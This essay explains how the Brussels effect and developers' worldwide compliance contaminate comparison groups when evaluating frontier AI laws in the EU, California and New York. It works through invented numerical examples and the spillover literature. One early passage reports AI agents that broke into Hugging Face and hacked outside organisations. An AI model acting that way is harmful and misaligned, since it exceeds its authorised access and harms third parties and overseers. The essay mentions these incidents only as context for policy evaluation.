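# How worldwide compliance and the Brussels effect contaminate comparisons of AI policy

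## Why comparing AI rules needs an untreated group

Several governments now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union was first, with its AI Act, and California and New York followed. To measure the effect of such a law, researchers would normally compare companies or places under it with an untreated group outside it, as they do for minimum wages or speed limits. This method is less reliable for frontier AI because there are few developers, they sell nearly everywhere, and one that changes its procedures to satisfy one government may well change them for all its customers. The law then also affects the places that researchers would use as the untreated group.

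In a year or two, a legislator might reasonably ask whether the EU's duties on frontier models have reduced serious incidents, some of which have already been reported. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-in as the first reported case of its kind. It came days before the European Commission gained the power to fine the providers of such models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

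Suppose incidents double in the year after August 2026. The duties might still have worked, because models grew more capable in that year and more people let them act on their own, so without the duties incidents might have tripled. If incidents halve instead, the duties might not be the cause, because developers had good reason to tighten their test environments after a public embarrassment, even without the law. To know whether the duties worked, the legislator would have to compare the actual number of incidents with the number that would have occurred in the same year had the EU imposed no duties. Statisticians call this second number the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The effect of the duties is the difference between the two numbers.

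The effect of an AI law should be measured against the precautions developers would have taken without it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) says in its opening findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Anthropic has had one since 2023. A law requiring a framework may change little at such a company in its first year. Anthropic supported California's law partly on the grounds that it stops companies from quietly dropping their commitments later, when competition gets harder. If that is right, much of the effect will appear only when a company would otherwise have backed out.

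Incidents are also hard to count consistently. The AI Act requires providers to report serious ones to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes an incident, "RubyGems", that OpenAI had not formally reported although the AI Office knew about it. In New York, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A new duty to report can also raise the number of known incidents while the true number falls. Evaluators therefore need an outcome that can be measured in the same way where the rule applies and where it doesn't, both before and after it takes effect.

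### Borrowing the missing number from somewhere else

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the EU without its duties, so evaluators estimate it from units that never had them. A unit can be a country, a company, or one company's service in one country. A treated unit is subject to the rule under study. An untreated unit is not affected by the rule in any way, which is a stricter condition than being outside its legal scope. Most of the difficulty in evaluating frontier AI rules comes from units that are outside a rule's legal scope but are still affected by it.

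The most common way to use an untreated group is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group over the same period. In a hypothetical example, two countries, North and South, each have their own chatbot companies, which sell only at home. In the first year, the northern companies have 20 serious incidents and the southern ones have 16. North then passes a safety rule. In the second year, North has 23 incidents and South has 26.

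Looking at North alone, one would say that incidents rose by 3 after the rule and that it failed. Comparing the two countries in the second year alone, one would say that North had 3 fewer than South and that the rule helped a little. Both readings leave something out. Incidents in South rose by 10 with no rule at all. Had North followed the same path, it would have gone from 20 to 30, and it had 23. The estimate is

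(23 − 20) − (26 − 16) = −7,

so the rule prevented seven incidents.

That answer depends on two assumptions. The first, which economists call parallel trends, is that North would have seen the same rise as South without the rule. This can fail for many ordinary reasons, for instance if North's companies were about to release much stronger models. The second is that North's rule did not affect South. The example is set up so that this holds. Southern companies have no customers in North and do not copy northern procedures, and South's parliament is not influenced by North's, so South would have seen the same rise of 10 if North had never legislated.

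### The no-interference assumption

The statistician David Cox discussed the second assumption in a 1958 book on planning experiments. In 1980 Donald Rubin made it part of what he called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA (the other part is that the treatment comes in a single version). *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how the assumption can fail with a field trial in which fertilizer seeps from one plot into the next, so the plot meant to show the yield without fertilizer has had some too.

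In their notation, yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) is the outcome of unit i when its own treatment status is zᵢ and the statuses of all the other units are z₋ᵢ. No interference means that

yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) = yᵢ(zᵢ; z′₋ᵢ)

for any two patterns z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ of treatment among the others. Put in terms of the example, South has the same number of incidents whether or not North has a rule. Where the equality fails for a unit that the rule does not bind, the difference is a spillover. Contamination is spillover onto the units that serve as the comparison group.

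A cash-transfer experiment in Kenya by Haushofer and Shapiro, which Aronow and colleagues retell, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The experimenters chose villages at random and gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients consumed an average of $235 a month, compared with $188 for neighbours who had received nothing and $217 for households in villages outside the programme. Recipients were therefore $47 a month better off than their neighbours, but only $18 better off than households in the other villages. The neighbours lived in the same place and faced the same prices as recipients, but they consumed $29 a month less than households in villages the programme never reached. Using only the neighbours for comparison would have more than doubled the apparent gain.

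In Kenya, the spillover went in the opposite direction from the benefit, so the comparison overstated the benefit. A safety rule that spreads will more often move outsiders in the same direction as insiders, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. Finding an untreated group is a harder problem. The Kenyan researchers had other villages to check against, but it is not obvious that frontier AI has an equivalent.

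### The Brussels effect

The best-known reason for doubt is the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2012 term for the EU's influence on markets beyond its borders. The effect is de facto when companies choose to apply an EU rule outside the EU, where local law doesn't require it. Bradford tied this to conditions such as the size of the EU's market and the cost of making a product differently for each region. The effect is de jure when other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's.

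Both forms of the Brussels effect differ from the AI Act's legal reach, though people often confuse them with it. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. OpenAI is therefore a treated company, even though it is based in California. But the Act gives customers in Brazil no rights. The de facto effect occurs if they still receive a model that went through the tests OpenAI ran for the EU, and the de jure effect occurs if Brazil's congress then writes the same tests into Brazilian law.

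Worldwide compliance and the Brussels effect both break the no-interference assumption, because what happens in Brazil depends on what the EU decided. In the extreme case, a developer does the same thing in both places, and a difference-in-differences comparison of the EU and Brazil gives an estimate of zero, however large the rule's effect.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must keep technical information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address dangers such as cyber offence and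 loss of control.

Models fall into these groups according to their training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations plus the ability to generate language. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither test depends on revenue.

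For the first year the Commission had no power to punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An evaluator who wants a clean "before" and "after" thus has to choose among several dates, and a company that prepared early will have changed its behaviour before any of them. (The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but not these.)

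Providers can sign the EU Code of Practice of 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. According to Soares, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. Meta cannot serve as the untreated company, because a provider that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Comparing Meta with the signatories would at best measure what the Code adds to the Act.

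California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, in most cases within 15 days. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, falls under the EU's stricter tier but not under SB 53.

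New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its thresholds match California's, at 10²⁶ operations and, for the heavier tier, $500 million in revenue. The text published by the New York State Senate is stricter than California's law in places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, naming their main owners, and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which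 excludes few services on the open internet. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its portal in November and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

### Three routes of contamination

A rule can reach the comparison group within one company, between companies, or between governments.

A developer rewrites its testing or paperwork for one jurisdiction and then uses the result everywhere. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that its new compliance framework would serve for that law "and other regulatory requirements". The RAISE Act makes this easier by letting a developer meet its disclosure duties inside a larger document such as a system card, the report that many developers publish with a new model. Anyone in the world can read a system card, so an evaluator who measures disclosure will find the same amount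 in New York and in Nairobi.

A rule's influence is harder to trace when it spreads between companies. A developer that no rule binds may copy one that has to comply, perhaps because customers have come to expect the same assurances. Laws can also encourage copying. RAISE requires large developers to describe how they build "industry consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and a practice that most of the industry adopted to comply with EU rules could come to count as one. But copying alone doesn't show that a rule caused it. Anthropic notes that other labs voluntarily adopted approaches like its 2023 policy before SB 53 made such practices mandatory, and some of that copying would have happened without any law.

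New York is the clearest case so far of AI rules spreading from one government to another, although its model was California's law and not the EU's. Hochul said that the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework", in a statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the later amendments as bringing the act into line with California's. A researcher who planned to use New York as the untreated comparison for California's SB 53 therefore has only one calendar year, 2026, and for most of that year developers already knew what New York would require of them from January 2027.

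## When a developer adopts one practice for the whole world

A rule can affect the comparison group even if no other legislature adopts it and no other company copies the practice it requires, because the developer it binds may follow that practice everywhere. Choosing one practice for the whole world is a business decision that political scientists and lawyers studied long before there were rules on AI. Most of their examples come from cars, chemicals and privacy.

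### From the California effect to the Brussels effect

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards adopted in California often end up applying elsewhere, which he called the California effect. In *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), Vogel says the prime example was car emissions. In the 1970s Los Angeles had very bad air, and California won an exemption that let it set stricter limits than the federal ones. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell in California, and they could save money by building the same car for other states.

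Governments may then adopt strict standards too, because a manufacturer that has already paid for cleaner engines gains from a strict standard at home when its local rivals have yet to pay. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) give this explanation in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* In a large sample of developing countries, they found that countries exporting more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter emission limits themselves.

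The effect is weaker in other areas. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of controlling pollution in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California's influence was minor at best. One likely reason is that much of this money is spent on cleaning up factories. A factory in Ohio can pollute as much as Ohio allows, even if it ships its products to Los Angeles.

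Rules on how a company makes something tend to spread less than rules on the product. Most frontier AI rules concern how a company works (its tests, security and reporting), but they can still spread because a frontier developer usually trains one model for all its customers, like a manufacturer with a single factory for the whole world. If a law changes how the developer makes that model, every customer gets the result.

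### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, built on Vogel's idea and set out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rule becomes the world's:

1. Market size. Companies must want the market enough to pay for access. An EU directive on recyclable car parts and heavy metals hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted.
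2. Regulatory capacity. The government needs expertise and the power to punish companies or exclude them.
3. Strict standards. It must want stricter rules than other governments do, since a company that meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change.
4. Inelastic targets. The people or things it regulates must be unlikely to move away. Consumers stay in Europe, but a trading firm can take its business to another financial centre.
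5. Non-divisibility. It must be impossible, or not worth the money, to follow the rule in one place and ignore it in others.

The EU meets the first four conditions fairly well for frontier AI. It accounts for 5 to 20 percent of worldwide AI spending, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). The Commission can now fine providers, EU rules are stricter than American ones on several points, and a developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters.

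Those four conditions only lead a company to comply inside the EU. Whether it does the same elsewhere depends on non-divisibility, which Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, said "does the most analytical work in the theory". Non-divisibility can have several causes. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal ended everywhere, because two companies cannot legally merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google had technical trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its operations worldwide. Dow Chemical could have made different chemicals for different markets but found a single process cheaper. Bradford adds that some companies could use different practices in different markets but choose not to, because they don't want to tell some customers that their interests matter less than those of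 Europeans.

Minimum wages, by contrast, are easily divisible, since an employer loses almost nothing by paying different wages in different countries. Bradford also counts car emissions as divisible, because carmakers now use different technologies to meet different regional limits, even though cars were Vogel's main example. So a practice can become divisible over time, and Bradford expects companies to look for technology that makes dividing easier.

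### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung turned the last condition into a comparison of profits. In their account, a company facing a new EU rule decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. It will sell one version worldwide if

Rₛ − Vₛ > Rₗ − Vₗ − Fₗ − D,

where every term refers to business outside the EU. Rₛ is the revenue from selling the strict version there and Vₛ is the compliance cost that grows with those sales. Rₗ and Vₗ are the same quantities for a laxer version, Fₗ is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The cost of designing the EU version does not appear, because the company has to pay it whatever it does elsewhere. An expensive rule can therefore spread easily, if most of the expense comes once.

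The cost of offering a separate EU version depends mainly on what Siegmann and Anderljung call forking, the point in development at which the two versions diverge. If they diverge early, for instance because they need different training data, the company has to do most of the work twice, but if they diverge late, changing a setting may be enough. The company also has to identify which customers are in the EU, though Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap. A company that already sells different versions in different regions is more likely to keep doing so. Where a few companies dominate an industry, they can all adopt the strict version without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

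A simpler version, which leaves revenue aside, shows what tips the decision. Let b be the yearly burden of the strict practice per dollar of sales, E the company's sales in the EU and N its sales elsewhere. One worldwide practice costs b(E + N). Splitting costs bE + D + pL, where p is the chance in a given year that the company makes a mistake, such as giving EU customers the wrong version, and L is what the mistake costs. The burden on EU sales is the same either way, so one practice is cheaper when

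bN < D + pL.

A hypothetical developer has sales of $2 billion in the EU and $8 billion elsewhere. The strict practice costs 0.5 percent of sales, a second version costs $30 million a year, and the chance of a mistake is 2 percent. A mistake costs $300 million, or 3 percent of worldwide sales, which is the AI Act's maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider of this size. The first row of the table gives the result in millions of dollars a year, and each other row changes one number.

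| Change to the invented example | One practice | Two practices | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46 | Two |
| Chance of a mistake is 5 percent | 50 | 55 | One |
| Second version also needs a $500 million training run | 50 | 546 | One |
| Burden is 3 percent of sales, for instance from lost features | 300 | 96 | Two |
| Burden is a flat $10 million, whatever the sales | 10 | 46 | One |

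Companies will use a separate version outside the EU when the burden of the strict practice grows with sales and a second version is cheap. When the burden is a fixed sum, they will keep one version, because extending the practice to other countries costs nothing more. If customers elsewhere like the strict practice, the burden b may even be negative outside the EU.

In the table, raising the chance of a mistake from 2 to 5 percent is enough to make the company replace two separate practices with one. The comparison group then goes from untreated to fully treated, although the company's duties have not changed. Enforcement could have a similar effect. Before the Commission could impose fines, mistakes cost a company less, so keeping separate practices was safer. Fines give a company more reason both to comply in the EU and to use the same practice everywhere. An evaluator who compares the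 periods before and after enforcement began may therefore find that the comparison group changed on the same day.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung analyzed the Commission's 2021 proposal, more than a year before negotiators agreed on the final Act. Most of the requirements they assessed were for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. They thought the requirements on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were reasonably likely to spread beyond the EU. Once a company has written the documentation, some customers elsewhere will appreciate it and few will object. Rules on training data might also spread, because following them only in the EU would mean developing separate versions of a system from an early stage. They would not spread if they required training on local data, because companies would then have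 to build separate versions anyway.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" considers it plausible that companies would apply new risk management systems worldwide, because the cost is mostly fixed. A study for the European Commission had put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. The paper is less certain about human oversight, which may need more staff as sales grow. A notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot costs little to show only in Europe, so the paper expects it to spread only if customers elsewhere come to see it as a sign of a trustworthy company. It expects the outright bans to have little effect on what companies do outside Europe.

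Siegmann and Anderljung said an effect was "likely for some" general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the Act would cover them, which was still in dispute. The Act does cover them, as *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes. But the duties on those models differ from the ones Siegmann and Anderljung analysed in detail, which the EU has postponed. Most of their forecasts are therefore still untested, and for frontier models their reasoning is safer to use than their conclusions.

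### Which parts of a frontier model a company can divide

A frontier model is the product of many separate practices, and a developer can divide some of them much more easily than others.

Training data is among the hardest things to vary by region. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy, and EU law lets copyright holders refuse to have their work used for training. A developer that wanted to ignore those refusals outside the EU would need a second dataset and a second model trained on it. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicts that American companies will respect the refusals outside the EU too.

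The same goes for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training is very expensive and serving one more country is cheap by comparison, so developers have a strong reason to use one set of weights for everyone. They can still adjust the model's behaviour for a single region, either with a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) or by filtering its answers. Siegmann and Anderljung called it an empirical question how far such late changes can go. A rule on how a model behaves may therefore be divisible even when a rule on how it is trained is not.

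What a company learns from evaluating a model before release, such as whether it can help with cyberattacks, is relevant everywhere the company offers that model. If the company fixes the weights after a bad result, users everywhere get the fix. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a company that finds a fault in the EU may feel compelled to fix it in the United States too, because American courts could conclude that it had good reason to expect the same fault there. They also speculate that some companies might keep their product and risk teams separate to avoid this. But a company can limit the delay from testing to the EU by releasing the model elsewhere while it finishes the tests that the EU requires.

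A developer could technically guard the model weights on its European servers better than those on its American ones. But a stolen copy works anywhere, and a thief will go for the least protected one, so a developer that wants to prevent theft has to protect every copy. One that only wants to satisfy a European inspector could do less.

People in any country can read a safety framework that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, whatever law prompted it. But a company can limit the promises in its framework by region, for example by writing that a procedure applies only to models it offers in the EU. An evaluator who counts published frameworks will see no difference between regions, even if the companies behave differently in each.

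A developer can easily report incidents in one jurisdiction without doing so in others, because each report goes to a particular authority, on that authority's terms and by its deadline. The monitoring that detects incidents is harder to limit to one jurisdiction, because it usually covers the whole service. The Center for AI Policy thinks companies could save a little by not tracking incidents outside the EU, but perhaps too little to justify a second process.

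Features that users see are the easiest to vary by region. A company can tell roughly where a customer is from their internet address or app store, and switch a function off. After European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer can also withhold a release from one region.

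Siegmann and Anderljung's idea that splitting a product into regional versions early in development is expensive explains well how companies handle data, weights and features. It explains paperwork and security less well, since whether those vary by region depends on who receives a document or where a thief can get in. This pattern makes evaluation harder, because how dangerous a model is depends largely on its data, its weights and the tests it went through, and companies will rarely vary those by region. Evaluators can easily observe regional differences in features and in reports to authorities, but often learn little about that danger from them.

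### When no regime is the strictest

None of the current AI laws in the EU, California and New York is stricter than the others on every point. The EU's covers smaller models than California's and requires a copyright policy, while California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and New York will make them name their main owners. The common claim that global companies follow the strictest regime therefore doesn't fit these laws. Neither does Siegmann and Anderljung's simplifying assumption that a product that complies with EU rules complies with everyone's.

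If a company cannot vary a practice by jurisdiction, the practice has to satisfy the most demanding law on each point. Different laws may be the most demanding on different points. Bradford pointed out in 2014 that companies could therefore end up with stricter standards than any single regulator had asked for.

This makes it harder to say which law caused which effect. Suppose, in another invented case, that the EU requires certain safety tests but lets companies keep the results secret, while an American state requires no tests but makes companies publish any they run. Together the two laws produce published safety tests, which neither would do alone. One researcher could reasonably credit the whole effect to the EU and another to the state, but adding their estimates together would count the same tests twice.

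A developer can adopt one practice worldwide only where the laws are compatible. If two governments each required developers to train only on local data, no single model could satisfy both, and a company would have to train separate models or leave one of the markets. Developers also do not need a single practice where they can follow each law separately. For example, a developer can send New York its report within 72 hours and still take 15 days to send California's.

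### The case for a limited effect

Alex Engler doubted that the EU would set the world's rules for AI. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, June 2022), Engler went through the draft Act provision by provision and looked at how companies build the systems it covers. Engler did expect worldwide changes to AI inside physical products such as medical devices, because making two versions requires two production lines. Even for these products, Engler expected the EU to set technical standards together with foreign companies and governments.

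For software, Engler distinguished between platforms and local systems. LinkedIn runs one connected network, and its algorithms learn from users everywhere, so a change made for Europe would affect the whole site. A company that builds hiring software for many employers already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, and could follow the Act only for the European ones. Engler argued that "code is far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt'". A developer might keep logs everywhere, since that is easy once the logging exists. But it might take less care over data and testing where no regulator could check, and skip human oversight there because of the cost. Engler was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that websites would tell people everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, but thought this would matter little.

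A frontier model is much more like LinkedIn than hiring software, because all customers share the same weights. Engler wrote before the final Act put duties on such models and did not analyse them separately. His argument still applies to what companies build around the weights. For example, having staff review suspicious conversations costs more as the number of users grows, and a developer could do less of it where no law requires it. In the cost comparison, such review has a high b and a low D, which favours splitting.

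The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2024. It expected large American companies to stay in the EU and mostly follow the Act at home too. It argued that many of the Act's requirements apply before or during training, so a company that wanted a non-compliant model for other markets might have to train twice. It saw only one reason to make separate products, which was that evaluations might delay launches in the EU, and it called this incentive "tenuous".

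This argument is convincing for data and weights, where a second training run would cost far more than compliance is likely to. It is weaker for duties that apply after training, such as monitoring and incident reports, where the Center relies on the claim that duplicating a process isn't worth the trouble. That may be true while the savings are small, but it gives no reason to expect uniform practice if they become large. The Center may also have dismissed delay too quickly. When competitors release new models every few months, a few weeks' head start outside the EU could be worth more than all the savings on paperwork.

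A company can also leave the EU altogether, but this would rarely make sense for large developers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists' estimate that the average AI company had a profit margin of 50 to 60 percent, and calculate that a rule adding 10 percent to costs would still leave a margin of 40 to 50 percent. Frontier developers spend far more on training than the average AI company, but they have to pay for training whether or not they sell in Europe, so this expense gives them no reason to leave. The main developers have signed the EU Code of Practice. The Center thought that some smaller companies might leave.

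When companies leave a market, the change can mislead an evaluator even if every remaining company behaves as before. Suppose ten companies sell models in the EU, six of them test their models thoroughly, and two of the other four leave because of the new rule. The share of providers in the EU that test thoroughly rises from 60 to 75 percent without any company testing more.

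## How spillovers distort an estimate of a rule's effect

When a developer responds to one country's rule by adopting a safeguard in every country, a comparison between countries misses some or all of the rule's effect.

Let T be the change in yearly incidents that two countries would both have seen without a rule. Let τ be the rule's effect on the country that adopts it, and σ its spillover on the other country. Incidents then change by T + τ in the first country and by T + σ in the second. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

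(T + τ) − (T + σ) = τ − σ.

The shared trend cancels out, but the spillover remains. The pass-through share s is the spillover divided by the effect, σ/τ, so the estimate is also equal to

τ(1 − s).

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, proved that the estimate equals τ − σ whatever route the spillovers take. Their proof assumes parallel trends and no reaction to the rule before it took effect.

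### One rule, different spillovers

In this example, the same companies now serve both of the invented countries, North and South. North has 40 incidents a year and South has 30, and without any rule each would have 20 more the next year. North adopts a rule that prevents 12 incidents there, so its total rises by only 8. The change in South depends on s.

| Case | s | Change in North | Change in South | Estimate | True effect on North | True effect on both |
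|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 0 | +8 | +20 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Half the effect reaches South | 0.5 | +8 | +14 | −6 | −12 | −18 |
| The full effect reaches South | 1 | +8 | +8 | 0 | −12 | −24 |
| Risky activity moves to South | −0.5 | +8 | +26 | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| The rule does nothing | undefined | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no spillover, the estimate is right. When half the effect reaches South, the estimate is half the true effect. When the full effect reaches South, the estimate is zero, the same as for a rule that did nothing, even though this rule prevented 12 incidents in each country.

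North's incidents rose by 8 in one case and by 20 in the other, but that difference helps only an evaluator who already knows that the trend was 20, and the evaluator was using South to find that out. Data from more years or companies would not help, because the estimate would settle closer to zero and look like strong evidence that the rule had failed.

When s is below one, more data helps, but the evaluator needs about 1/(1 − s)² times as much to detect the effect as without spillovers. That is four times as much at s = 0.5 and 25 times as much at s = 0.8.

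The table's last column gives the effect on both countries together, τ(1 + s). The more a rule helps the other country, the more it achieves overall, but the worse it looks in the estimate. The rule with the best estimate pushes risky activity into South, and it prevents the fewest incidents overall of the four rules that have any effect. To avoid this problem, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, define a measure that averages, over the whole population, the difference between what happened under the policy and what would have happened without it. They consider it arguably the most relevant measure for policy.

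The pass-through share can also exceed one. If South's users had weaker protection before the rule, the same safeguard might prevent 15 incidents there and only 12 in North. The estimate would then be +3, as if the rule had caused incidents.

Spillovers may have hidden an effect in research on American Empowerment Zones, poor neighbourhoods where the federal government gives businesses incentives to locate. One team compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had applied unsuccessfully to become zones, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another team compared the zones with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, points out that both results make sense if the zones also helped the neighbourhoods next door.

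In that case, distance gave researchers a reason to trust one comparison group over the other. Distance is little help when a developer serves a model worldwide from one set of weights. Some other country may still be unaffected, but Celli and colleagues show that difference-in-differences works only if the researcher can tell which units are unaffected.

### When the risk moves elsewhere

A safety rule can also make other places more dangerous, in which case s is negative and the estimate is too large. California's carbon market, which began in 2013, is a well-documented example. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 percent relative to plants in other states. But they raised emissions at their plants elsewhere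 by 29 percent relative to plants of companies with no Californian plants. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21 percent. Companies with easier access to money changed their emissions little in either place.

The companies that shifted emissions usually had similar plants with spare capacity in other states. Anyone who compared those companies' Californian plants only with their plants elsewhere would have counted the increase in emissions there as part of the program's success.

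AI companies could respond similarly. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a national regulator has no authority outside its territory, so a determined actor can run its trained models abroad (inference) instead of complying. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) expects regulated companies to shift some functions across borders, so that harm reappears elsewhere while the regulated place looks safer. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this and calls the idea that Chinese AI development is a "wild west" largely a myth. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the warning because it supports the case for lighter rules.

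According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some readers see the AI Act's territorial provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating. But a developer can still leave the market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies might leave the UK if it required things they didn't already do, and considers a Brussels effect more likely than a London one because the EU's market is larger. A company that leaves has no reason to change its practice elsewhere, so the same rule could have a large s in the EU and an s near zero in the UK.

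Both kinds of spillover can happen at once. Suppose a developer builds a safeguard into its model, and South gets 60 percent of the benefit that North gets. Some people in North who wanted to misuse the model switch to a less careful provider based in South, and the extra harm in South equals 20 percent of the benefit in North. Then s is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the two spillovers had been equal, they would have cancelled out, making s zero and the estimate correct.

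Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*, shows that spillovers can bias an estimate in either direction, even in a randomized trial. A simple comparison of participants and non-participants measures the effect on a participant with no participating neighbours, plus the average spillover on participants, minus the average spillover on non-participants. The bias is the difference between the two average spillovers, which can be positive, negative or zero.

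The bias can also be very large. In Bogotá, researchers held a lottery among schoolchildren and paid for the winners' attendance. In families with three registered children, winners' attendance was 0.6 percentage points higher than losers', a difference that chance could easily explain. But attendance was 16.4 points higher for a child who was the family's only winner than for children in families without a winner, and losers with a winning sibling gained about 14 points. The payments had raised attendance for nearly everyone in a winning family, so comparing winners with losers showed almost no effect.

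A famous study of minimum wages shows how much can depend on the sign of a spillover. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared its fast-food restaurants with those in eastern Pennsylvania. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalents in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, an estimated gain of 2.75 jobs per restaurant. Most of that estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. Mealli and Viviens suggest that some Pennsylvanians may have looked for better-paid work across the border, so the new wage could have caused part of the fall. The raise might even have reduced employment in both states, but by more in Pennsylvania. If it instead increased employment in Pennsylvania, the true gain in New Jersey was larger than 2.75.

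A contaminated estimate is still useful if evaluators can defend a claim about the spillover's direction. The estimate is a lower bound on the harm a safety rule prevented if the rule also made the comparison group safer, and an upper bound if the rule made that group less safe.

Mealli and Viviens prove that even when a rule also affects the comparison group, the estimate has the right sign if the rule affects the treated group more. They cite a study of California's 1998 ban on affirmative action at its public universities, which compared students from underrepresented minorities with other students. The other students gained places from the ban, but there were four times as many of them, so the average effect on them was probably smaller.

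This argument relies on the number of university places being limited, so it doesn't apply to a safeguard in a shared model, which can give a billion users elsewhere the same protection as a user in the EU. For such safeguards there is a good case that s is positive, and s may be close to one. For misuse by people who can choose another provider, s could well be negative. An evaluator should therefore justify the sign of s separately for each outcome.

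### Why synthetic control can be worse

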